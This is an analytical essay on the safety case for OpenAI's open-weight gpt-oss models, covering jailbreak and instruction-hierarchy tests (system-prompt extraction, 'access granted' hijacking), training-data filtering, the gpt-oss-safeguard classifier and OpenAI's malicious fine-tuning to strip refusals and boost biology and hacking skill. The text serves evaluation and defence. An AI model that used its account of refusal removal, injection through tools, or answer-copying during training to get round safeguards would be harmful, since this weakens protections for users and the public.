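The rules trained into gpt-oss date from before August 2025, and the model came without an equivalent of Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that lets OpenAI change policies in its own products without retraining the model. Safety Reasoner checks content against the current policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that OpenAI often starts with strict policies for new models and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In some launches, this safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing.

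OpenAI tested the models' refusals with StrongReject, which inserts a known jailbreak into a request the model should refuse. Across four kinds of request, the share of answers that weren't unsafe was 0.979 to 0.993 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.960 to 0.982 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.974 to 0.991 for o4-mini. gpt-oss-120b scored higher than o4-mini on two of the four and less than a percentage point lower on the others. gpt-oss-20b never scored higher than o4-mini, but was at most two points behind. OpenAI fairly describes these results as "similar to o4-mini".

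This test uses known jailbreaks, which developers train their models against, so it doesn't show that gpt-oss resists 98% of serious attacks. On the red-teamers' biology prompts described in the ChatGPT agent card, only 77.9% of o4-mini's answers were safe. Those prompts came from specialists looking for weak points in one field, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI published no result for gpt-oss on those prompts, but the model could easily do about as badly as o4-mini, since the two are about level on known jailbreaks.

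A small failure rate also matters more when users can retry without limit. The failure rate behind gpt-oss-120b's lowest score is 2.1%. If each attempt independently had that chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.979^100, or about 88%. In ChatGPT, OpenAI might well ban the user before the hundredth attempt. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, though, and some requests may never work.

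### The instruction hierarchy

Developers normally control a chatbot by writing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. For example, a bank might tell its assistant to discuss only the bank's products and to keep certain details private. This works only if the model follows the bank's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank messages by their source. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, and text returned by tools comes last. Separate system and developer levels let a hosting company set rules for the developers who rent the model from it, while those developers set rules for their own users. OpenAI taught the model this ranking with examples of conflicting messages, in which it had to follow the higher-ranked one. The ranking relies on the harmony format, which labels each message with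 its role, so it may work less well if a developer ignores the format.

In each test, a user's message conflicts with a higher-ranked one. In the extraction test, the user tries to get the model to reveal the exact system message. In the hijacking test, the user tries to make it say "access granted", which the system message forbids unless a secret condition is met. In the other tests, the model has to withhold a phrase or a password. A perfect score is 1.

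| Test | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of the system message | 0.993 | 0.832 | 0.881 |
| Hijacking ("access granted") | 0.917 | 0.780 | 0.639 |
| Phrase, set in system message | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.793 |
| Phrase, set in developer message | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.661 |
| Password, set in system message | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.947 |
| Password, set in developer message | 0.947 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

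The gap is widest for extraction, where gpt-oss-120b failed about 17% of the time, roughly 24 times as often as o4-mini (0.7%). gpt-oss-20b failed the hijacking test 36% of the time, more than four times as often as o4-mini. gpt-oss-120b comes close to o4-mini at protecting phrases and passwords, and does better in one case. gpt-oss-20b is much worse at protecting phrases. OpenAI says it doesn't know why the gpt-oss models fall behind.

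The system message is many developers' main safeguard because it takes minutes to write and requires no machine-learning skill. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that a developer may be less able to stop a jailbreak with a system message in gpt-oss than OpenAI is in o4-mini. gpt-oss therefore needs more outside protection than o4-mini, although it comes with less.

OpenAI says developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. This is an advantage over a closed model, whose users have to wait for the company that makes it to respond. But fine-tuning requires collecting examples, training the model and checking that nothing else got worse. A small business that chose gpt-oss because it was free probably won't do that work, although a company with a machine-learning team can.

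The tests also leave out two conflicts that matter in practice. No test includes a developer message that conflicts with the system message, even though OpenAI says it taught the hierarchy to stop developers from getting around a host's guardrails. The tests also don't include hostile instructions that arrive through a tool, such as a web page that tells the model to ignore its user. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent against hostile web pages, and it designed gpt-oss to browse the web and run code too.

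Even a perfect hierarchy wouldn't restrain the person who holds the weights, because that person writes the system message.

### The pre-training filter

Unlike teaching refusals, filtering the training text can keep a model from learning how to do something, so an attacker has to supply the knowledge rather than simply unlock it. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous material and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

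Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the cut by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which scores about the same on general benchmarks such as GPQA and AIME. OpenAI hadn't made the same cut in o4-mini's data, so if the cut had worked, o4-mini should have been better at biology. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data as for gpt-oss, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it knew. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, which indicated that the cut had no substantial effect.

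Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains. They also suggest, more reassuringly, that attackers may not gain much by giving gpt-oss more biology text. The comparison supports this only weakly, because halving a large amount of ordinary biology text could make no difference even if adding a small set of well-chosen hazardous documents would make a large one. The comparison also doesn't test the GPT-4o filters, since OpenAI filtered o4-mini's training data too, possibly with similar filters.

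In *Deep Ignorance*, published the same month, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result from a different experiment. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same architecture and amount of training, but differed in whether their training text had been filtered. The filter began with a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest version removed any document containing at least two of them, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version passed flagged documents from the final phase to a second classifier, which restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

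O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that a model could guess from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' general knowledge showed no sign of damage.

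The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Earlier work had found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo such suppression. Here, even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text undid it, but left the filtered models unchanged.

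O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to this protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and someone able to run it could also run a longer one. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models also answered well when given a passage of dangerous information that contained the answer. Adding a second defence fixed this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

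Of the several things that could explain why filtering worked here and not for gpt-oss, the amount removed seems the most important. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted losing many harmless ones. OpenAI left about half of the biology text in those datasets, and a model can still learn a technique from half of the documents that describe it if there are many of them.

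Model size may also matter, because a larger model may pick up a fact from fewer mentions or infer it from related material. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models and was trained on trillions of tokens. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need stricter filtering.

The two teams also used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested whether a model remembers specific facts, the ability that removing documents from the training data should weaken most. OpenAI's biology tests depend more on reasoning about experiments, and a model can learn to reason from material on chemistry, medicine or mathematics. OpenAI also compared two models that differ in many ways besides the removal of documents, so it could have missed a modest effect.

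Casper and colleagues suspect that the success of filtering depends on details of this kind. They are well placed to judge but not neutral, because the two researchers who led *Deep Ignorance* are also the first two names on their paper. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this because OpenAI hasn't published how much text its filters removed or how often they missed something. *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering can protect an open model, but the published evidence gives little reason to think OpenAI's filtering did much to protect gpt-oss. An attacker could also have gpt-oss use a browser to look up some of what it didn't learn in training.

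### gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025, twelve weeks after gpt-oss, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that developers can use to rebuild one of the missing steps. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning the two gpt-oss models and released them under the same licence and usage policy.

An ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It isn't given the policy behind the labels, so if the policy changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain it. Each time gpt-oss-safeguard runs, the developer gives it a written policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews. The developer can read the reasoning, rewrite an unclear rule and try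 again the same day.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from three tests. In the first column of the table, the model judges each text under several policies at once and gets credit only if every verdict is right. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine how much of the harmful content a classifier catches with how often the content it flags is harmful.

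| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning model) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The extra training clearly helped with applying several policies at once, where both classifiers beat the original gpt-oss models by more than 11 points and slightly outperform GPT-5. But OpenAI's internal tool scores about six points higher than the larger classifier. On the two public datasets, the differences are small, and the smaller classifier does as well as the larger. The technical report has no separate results for biology, so developers can't compare these classifiers with the monitor used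 for ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI names two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and the model is slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI's own solution is to use small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look.

When tested as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against, the classifiers also scored lower on the hijacking test (0.728 and 0.512) than the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI considers this weakness less important for an internal tool. But a moderation tool reads text written by the people it is supposed to catch, and some of them will include instructions to it. The test doesn't measure how often those instructions would work, so developers should check this before relying on the classifier.

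OpenAI didn't repeat its worst-case testing for this release. It reasoned that it had added no biology or cybersecurity data, so the earlier results for gpt-oss still applied.

gpt-oss-safeguard is a separate model, and gpt-oss runs perfectly well without it. Developers decide "how, if at all" to use its verdicts, as OpenAI puts it. It can help a company screen what its customers send and receive. Someone running gpt-oss at home to cause harm will just leave it out. Publishing the classifier has a cost too, since a person who wants to get past a website's filter can practise on their own copy, though they would have to guess the site's policy.

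OpenAI has kept adding to this set of tools. Its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety software, explains how to write policies the classifier can apply. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). It has released newer models mostly through its own products and API. None of the nine entries on its release page from 9 July to 4 November 2026, which include GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, announces an open-weight model.

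## How OpenAI fine-tuned the model to estimate the worst case

The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer. An attacker would train those refusals away, so the score doesn't measure what the model could help them do.

To estimate the worst case, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and in cybersecurity, then measured the result. They call this malicious fine-tuning. On OpenAI's page for the paper, they say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model, so that decision depended partly on how well they imitated a real attacker.

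Other developers of open models had rarely published anything like it. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who credits the company for fine-tuning the model at all. Adler adds that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, but didn't keep the commitment and later removed it.

### The assumed attacker

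Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data on a dangerous subject, and a large computing budget, such as seven figures in US dollars. The attacker can do a lot of further training on a finished model but lacks the expertise and computing power to build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

That budget is large compared with the cost of training the model itself. thezvi puts the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b at $4.2 million to $8.4 million, or $2 to $4 for each of the 2.1 million chip-hours. At those prices, $1 million buys 250,000 to 500,000 chip-hours, or 12% to 24% of the reported training run. A budget near the top of the seven-figure range would cover the whole run. So a lack of knowledge is mostly what keeps this attacker from building a rival model. thezvi likewise thinks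 the real cost is in collecting the data and working out how to train on it.

Wallace and colleagues don't report how much computing their fine-tuning used, and OpenAI defers cost estimates in the card. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used as much computing in its simulated attack as the assumed attacker could.

The test assumes an attacker who is an expert in machine learning, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about help to novices. These can be different people, since an expert could train a dangerous version and upload it for a novice to download. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has, which makes their test harsher than one in which the novice does all the work.

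### Removing the refusals

OpenAI began with anti-refusal training. It gave gpt-oss unsafe requests in an extra round of reinforcement learning and rewarded answers that complied. After OpenAI adjusted the training settings slightly, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA.

Keeping those scores matters for the test. If the training had damaged the model, a low biology score might have reflected that damage, and a more careful attacker could have done better. OpenAI had already used this method to make anti-refusal versions of other recent models, including the one behind ChatGPT agent.

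Wallace and colleagues report results for the anti-refusal version separately from the versions with further training, so readers can see how much of a change comes from compliance and how much from added skill. In biology, they attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. OpenAI had already trained the released gpt-oss to use a browser, and people with modest resources have removed refusals from many earlier models, so an attacker with far less than a seven-figure budget could probably get much of the same improvement.

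In cybersecurity, this stage had nothing to remove. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in OpenAI's hacking tests.

### Training for biology

OpenAI continued with reinforcement learning for domain training, with the software it uses to train its reasoning models and with gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. Wallace and colleagues describe the process only in outline and kept the resulting weights private, because a full account would also help attackers.

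In the biology runs, the model could search the web while it worked on a question, alternating between reasoning and reading web pages before it answered. When the answer was good, the training reinforced the whole sequence, including the searches. OpenAI focused on browsing because its earlier work had found that web access substantially raises scores on biology tests.

OpenAI trained the model on public sets of biology and chemistry questions, in-house sets, the browsing data it had used for its Deep Research product, and the anti-refusal data. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, had helped create one of the in-house sets. In early experiments, the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI added training data aimed at that weakness.

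Some of this training material resembled the tests. One public training set comes from LAB-Bench, which also includes the protocol questions OpenAI used to evaluate the model. OpenAI also trained on the WMDP questions, which *Deep Ignorance* had used as a test. Training on questions similar to the test usually raises the score more than the underlying ability. For a safety test, this errs on the side of caution, because any distortion makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

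### Training for cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web. These challenges suit reinforcement learning well because a submitted flag is either right or wrong.

OpenAI divided the challenges by difficulty. It trained the model on 264 of them, from the high-school, college and uncategorised sets, and kept the professional ones for the final test. OpenAI used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to help decide when to stop training, since a model that trains too long on one set of challenges can get worse at new ones.

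Domain training made little difference here. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, training gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3, and a variation in which gpt-oss first rewrote those attempts in its own words. Neither approach helped, and none of these extra methods, including changes to how the model ran at test time, added more than four percentage points.

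Wallace and colleagues found that the model usually failed for reasons unrelated to hacking. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. It didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and what it found by browsing helped in only 4%. They infer that cybersecurity training could do little to improve a model that OpenAI had already trained extensively to use tools.

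This explains the small gains, but it also weakens the case that OpenAI got the most out of the model. A better program around the model might fix the poor time management and forgotten hints without changing the weights.

### Stopping the model from looking up the answers

A model with a browser can cheat on most public hacking challenges because their solutions are online, and reinforcement learning rewards any method that produces the right answer, including copying it. If OpenAI had allowed this, the training would have taught the model to find answer pages, and the test scores would have been meaningless.

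For the hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for every site with a written solution or source code, repeated the search several times, and blocked all the sites it found. They also blocked any page containing the correct flag or the challenge's name, unless the name was a common security term. They saw no cheating through the browser.

The biology tests had similar protection against cheating. On the protocol questions, for example, the model couldn't open protocols.io, a site where scientists share their methods. OpenAI also ran a classifier over the model's browsing on the protocol and virology questions to look for cheating, and staff reviewed everything it flagged.

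Undetected cheating by gpt-oss would have inflated its scores and made it look more dangerous. But OpenAI also judged gpt-oss by comparing it with o3, so inflated o3 scores would have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. OpenAI removed this problem for one of the most important tests, the protocol questions, by rerunning o3 with a blocklist.

The blocklists make the tests better at measuring whether the model can solve a problem whose answer isn't online. But a real attacker could open protocols.io, so the tests are worse at measuring how much the model helps someone when the answer is online.

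### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI skipped malicious fine-tuning because it judged the model far from High capability. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss on many software and research tasks, so further training by an attacker would bring out little new ability. The cybersecurity results give this some support, since extra training in that area didn't fix the model's general weaknesses at long tasks.

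OpenAI reports three self-improvement tests in the card:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fix real bugs in public software (477 tasks) | 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b and 60.7% for gpt-oss-20b, at high effort |
| OpenAI PRs | reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's staff | both models two percentage points below o4-mini |
| PaperBench | replicate 10 published AI research papers from scratch | below o3 and o4-mini |

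The SWE-bench Verified percentages come from the card's chapter on ordinary capabilities and differ slightly from the results in its chapter on severe risks. In the capabilities chapter, o3 scores one point higher than o4-mini, and gpt-oss-120b is about six points behind both. OpenAI describes all the models as performing similarly in the risk chapter, where o4-mini scores one point higher than o3. The two chapters probably draw on different runs. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, because Wallace and colleagues put even OpenAI's strongest models of the time solidly below High in this category.

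The paper and the card also differ on which tests OpenAI ran. Wallace and colleagues say the card covers five: the three in the table, a test based on paid freelance software jobs (SWE-Lancer), and interview questions for OpenAI's research engineers. They also say it covers both the anti-refusal version and the released one. The card and OpenAI's web edition of it list only the three tests in the table, and the card's discussion of them doesn't mention an anti-refusal version. The card for o3 and o4-mini had five self-improvement tests, so Wallace and colleagues may have been working from an earlier plan. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference, and the missing results would be useful because this is the one category without domain training.

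OpenAI has since dropped SWE-bench Verified from its tests. In the card for a later coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, it lists OpenAI PRs and PaperBench along with two tests that it didn't use for gpt-oss. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents to write code and run experiments, often several at once. This doesn't make gpt-oss more capable, but a developer releasing the weights of a current frontier model would have a much harder time arguing that self-improvement is too remote to need testing on a fine-tuned model.

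### What a real attacker could do differently

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. One is that their training sets were small and patchy. The hacking exercises included plenty of cryptography but no zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. An attacker who wanted a model skilled with zero-days would collect examples to train it on.

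Wallace and colleagues also used simple scaffolds, the programs that run the model, give it tools and feed back the results. Other researchers have improved hacking performance with scaffolds that track progress and give parts of the job to separate copies of the model. Wallace and colleagues mention specialised security software and combinations of several models as further options.

Scaffolding can change a score a great deal. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, while a public leaderboard that uses a different scaffold lists it at 26%. OpenAI hadn't published the scaffold behind its figure. The comparison partly favours OpenAI, which evidently knows how to get good results from its model. But it also shows how much a capable model's score can drop with the wrong setup, and nobody knows whether OpenAI's basic hacking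 setup was close to the best one. The paper also cites a February 2026 post in which OpenAI argues that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability.

The most important omission may be additional pre-training, in which an attacker trains the model on large amounts of new text before training it on tasks. Reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses what it already knows. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge, and that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out could increase those capabilities further. They had some evidence against a large effect, since cutting part of the biology text by half hadn't noticeably weakened gpt-oss. But they didn't try adding text, which an attacker with the money for a tenth of the original training run could afford to do. Finding and preparing the right documents would be harder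 than paying for the computing.

Attackers can also use methods and data that didn't exist in 2025. The failed supervised fine-tuning experiment used a predecessor of o3 as the teacher model, and someone repeating it today could use a much stronger one.

### The near-final checkpoint

Wallace and colleagues ran their tests on a near-final checkpoint, a copy of gpt-oss-120b saved shortly before OpenAI finished training it. They say its capabilities are similar to the finished model's but give no figures. The model card's results are for the release version, but OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it repeated the malicious fine-tuning on that version.

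The paper's estimate is for a different model from the one people downloaded. This is probably a minor problem, because the last steps of a long training run seldom change a model much, and any late improvement in skills that OpenAI was already training would also show up in the card's ordinary results. Still, readers have to take OpenAI's word that the difference is small.

### Companies that retrain and republish

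In a footnote, METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, identifies a larger gap. OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining of gpt-oss and releases the new weights. Such a company might make the model more dangerous by accident.

Wallace and colleagues recognise part of this route, writing that dangerous skills can be a by-product of training for harmless purposes such as general science, because both draw on the same knowledge. Their threat model excludes the start-up because of its resources, regardless of its intentions.

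There is a reasonable argument for a limit of this kind. An organisation with enough money and skill could start from another open model or build its own, so withholding gpt-oss wouldn't stop it. Without a limit, the worst case for any open model would include whatever the best laboratories could build on top of it, and no release could pass.

The argument is more convincing for a malicious organisation than for METR's start-up. A company that wants a good biology assistant has no reason to build a model from scratch if gpt-oss is free, and it might publish its version without running tests like OpenAI's. Novices could then download a model that no attacker within OpenAI's budget could have made. Smaller improvements can also add up, since each person who fine-tunes an open model can start from someone else's version.

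### An upper bound or a strong estimate

OpenAI describes its tests in two ways that seem to conflict. In the card's biology section, it refers to conditions "designed to test the upper-bound capabilities of the model". In the cybersecurity section, it says the results "likely represent lower bounds", because better scaffolds or other methods could substantially raise the scores.

The second description is the correct one in both fields. Let M be all the modifications an attacker within the threat model could make, and let C(m) be how capable the model is after modification m. The worst case is the highest value of C(m) over everything in M. OpenAI tried a small set of modifications, T, so it found the highest value over T, and

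max of C over T ≤ max of C over M.

Trying more modifications can raise the left side but can't show that the two sides are equal. An upper bound needs a separate argument that no modification outside T would do better.

An attacker using reinforcement learning would probably do worse than OpenAI did. OpenAI's training software is among the best in the world, and the company had in-house data that attackers lack and knew what the tests would measure. This argument doesn't extend to additional pre-training or elaborate scaffolds, which OpenAI either didn't try or tried only in simple forms. For those, it has only indirect evidence that the gains would be small.

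OpenAI produced a strong estimate of what a capable attacker could have achieved in the summer of 2025. This estimate is far more informative than a refusal rate, but how much safety it provides depends on how far below the High threshold the model scored. The omissions hardly matter if the gap was large, but if it was small, a better scaffold or a few billion words of well-chosen text could be enough to close it.

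Wallace and colleagues kept "worst-case" in the title of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the abstract, they now write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release "is limited", a more modest claim than the title suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, looked at the biology tests in August 2025 and was mostly satisfied with them. According to thezvi, he still saw about a 25% chance that people would later conclude gpt-oss-120b had been High all along, though he thought releasing it made the world safer on balance.

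## What the fine-tuned model scored in biology and cybersecurity

The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did well on written questions about biology, including questions about making a biological threat, but it did worse than human experts at working out why an experiment had failed. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference, and the model couldn't break into any of five practice networks on its own.

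OpenAI compared the results with the scores of human specialists and of o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used an anti-refusal copy of o3 to approximate what an attacker could already get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

### Five biology tests

The table gives the expert scores and the position of the fine-tuned model relative to them.

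| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | explain the steps in creating a biological threat, in long written answers | about 20% | above |
| Virology troubleshooting | say what went wrong in a virology experiment, multiple choice | 40% (average) | above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | answer questions on know-how that people rarely write down, multiple choice | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | between the two |
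| ProtocolQA | correct an error in a published lab procedure, in a short answer | 54%, and a median of 42% | below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | correct an error in an unpublished lab procedure, in a short answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

The long-form questions cover five stages of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing the agent), formulation and release. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview without the usual safety measures marked the answers. OpenAI compared the model's marks with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the marking schemes.

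This is the only one of the five tests that the released gpt-oss refused to any great extent. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from zero to above that of the experts, which Wallace and colleagues put at approximately 20%. In the card, OpenAI concludes that all the anti-refusal versions of gpt-oss and the rival models it tested seem able to put together information on all five stages.

The tacit knowledge test covers the same five stages. Some of its questions are meant to be so obscure to anyone outside the field that a person might have to track down a paper's author to get the answer. Others have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI and Gryphon wrote the set privately and never published it, so the model can't have seen it in training.

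OpenAI compared the models with two expert scores on this test. For the consensus score of 80%, it graded the answer that the most experts chose on each question. Pooling answers cancels out individual mistakes, so a group usually scores higher than nearly all its members. The other score, 63%, belongs to an expert who did better than about four-fifths of the others. Every model OpenAI tested scored between the two, so on these questions the fine-tuned gpt-oss did better than a strong specialist working alone but worse than a panel of them.

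The virology set has 350 questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from new biotechnology. All the models beat the human average of 40%, and o3 scored highest. The average is an easier standard than an 80th-percentile score because it includes the weaker half of the group.

The model did worse on the two tests of laboratory procedures, or protocols. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse and removed the choices, which makes guessing much harder. Each question contains a common published protocol with a glaring error added and a description of the bad result, and the task is to fix the protocol. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the same questions, and no model reached their median score of 42%.

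OpenAI built a new benchmark, TroubleshootingBench, because a model might know the answers to questions about published protocols from its training data. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions about each procedure. Each question described a realistic mistake, such as grinding up tissue the wrong way, and its result.

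OpenAI received more than 100 procedures and kept 52. Twelve experts and the models answered the same 52 questions, one per procedure. OpenAI set its warning threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%. All the models scored below it, and o3 came closest.

Both protocol tests are small. For a model that scores about 40% on 108 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points either way. For a score of 35% on 52 questions, the margin is about 13 points. A near miss on either test would therefore be weak evidence that a model is worse than the experts. Wallace and colleagues write that the models fall "far short of expert humans" at protocol debugging in general. In its summary of TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI reports that the models scored below the threshold but does not describe the gap as large.

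### Why protocol debugging counted for so much

According to METR, o3 was close to the High threshold and had already beaten the experts on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA. If a model matched o3 on the other three and also beat the experts on ProtocolQA, there might have been no test left for it to fail. METR therefore focused several of its recommendations on ProtocolQA.

METR's count of the tests o3 passed depends on which expert score OpenAI used for tacit knowledge. No model beat the consensus score of 80%, so METR presumably counted o3 as passing because it beat the lower score of 63%. By the 80% standard, o3 would have passed two of the four tests, and ProtocolQA would have been less decisive. OpenAI hasn't published the scores a model has to exceed to count as High.

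It makes sense to give debugging so much weight because a novice who follows written instructions for growing a virus will probably have an experiment fail at some point, and the instructions won't explain why. An experienced scientist could, but if the model can't, the novice may be stuck, however well the model explained the procedure. The errors in ProtocolQA are also obvious and occur in well-known procedures, so a model that misses many of them is unlikely to do better with a subtle mistake in an obscure procedure.

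The High threshold is about meaningful help to a novice, which a comparison with PhD scientists doesn't measure directly. A model could find fewer errors than the median scientist and still find far more than the novice would alone. The test also allows the model only one short answer, while a real user could ask for several possible explanations, try them in turn and report back. A study of novices using gpt-oss in a laboratory would have been better evidence, but OpenAI didn't report one.

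OpenAI tried to train away the model's weakness at debugging protocols. It had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. The model still didn't reach the expert score on ProtocolQA. This is some evidence that an attacker couldn't easily fix the problem, but it is limited because o3, which wrote the errors, was itself worse than the experts at debugging. An attacker working with a good laboratory biologist could collect real mistakes to train on.

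gpt-oss can't process images, which the card gives as another reason to think the model would be of limited use in a laboratory. A photograph of a cell culture may show what went wrong more clearly than any description. This is inconvenient, but a user could describe the photograph or have another model describe it.

Wallace and colleagues also tried consensus, in which several copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice question separately and the most common answer is used. Adding more copies didn't raise the tacit knowledge score. Voting only removes random mistakes. If the model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a vote of eleven copies would be right about 75% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote would be right about 25% of the time. The flat result suggests that the model mostly repeated the same mistakes, or that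 voting helped on some questions and hurt on others by roughly the same amount.

### SecureBio's tests

Wallace and colleagues also worked with SecureBio to run the fine-tuned model on four further tests, all in text:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with particular pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods in molecular biology.
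- The virology troubleshooting test, VCT, is an updated version of the virology test in the card. Wallace and colleagues used the 101 questions that don't need an image.
- World-class Biology has 70 open questions on rare expertise, such as inferring the result of an unusual experiment. Markers grade the answers against a detailed scheme.

On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The lead over DeepSeek is fairly weak evidence that gpt-oss is more capable. On a test of 101 questions, a single score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Averaging four tests and giving both models the same questions narrow that margin, but a 3-point lead could still be mostly luck. OpenAI also says DeepSeek's results are somewhat uncertain because of the program that let it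 browse the web.

OpenAI says in the card that SecureBio also tested the model on long biological design tasks and on tasks in which it acted as an agent, and red-teamed it by hand. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, which was not fine-tuned for the comparison, but worse than o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

gpt-oss matched o3 on the four question sets but fell behind when SecureBio included longer tasks. This fits OpenAI's own tests, where gpt-oss did better on biology knowledge than on applying it. The comparison with o3 therefore depends on the mix of tests, and knowledge questions alone would have made gpt-oss look closer to the High threshold.

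### Professional hacking challenges

OpenAI tested the cybersecurity version on the professional capture-the-flag challenges, which it had kept out of the 264 used for training. An in-house expert sorted the challenges by difficulty. To solve a professional challenge, the model had to chain at least two steps of an attack and do more than copy a textbook example.

The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on these challenges, according to the card. Wallace and colleagues found a slight improvement over the original gpt-oss, but it was small enough to be due to chance. On the college-level challenges, o3 did best and the original gpt-oss-120b came second. OpenAI left the fine-tuned model out of that comparison because it had trained the model on those challenges.

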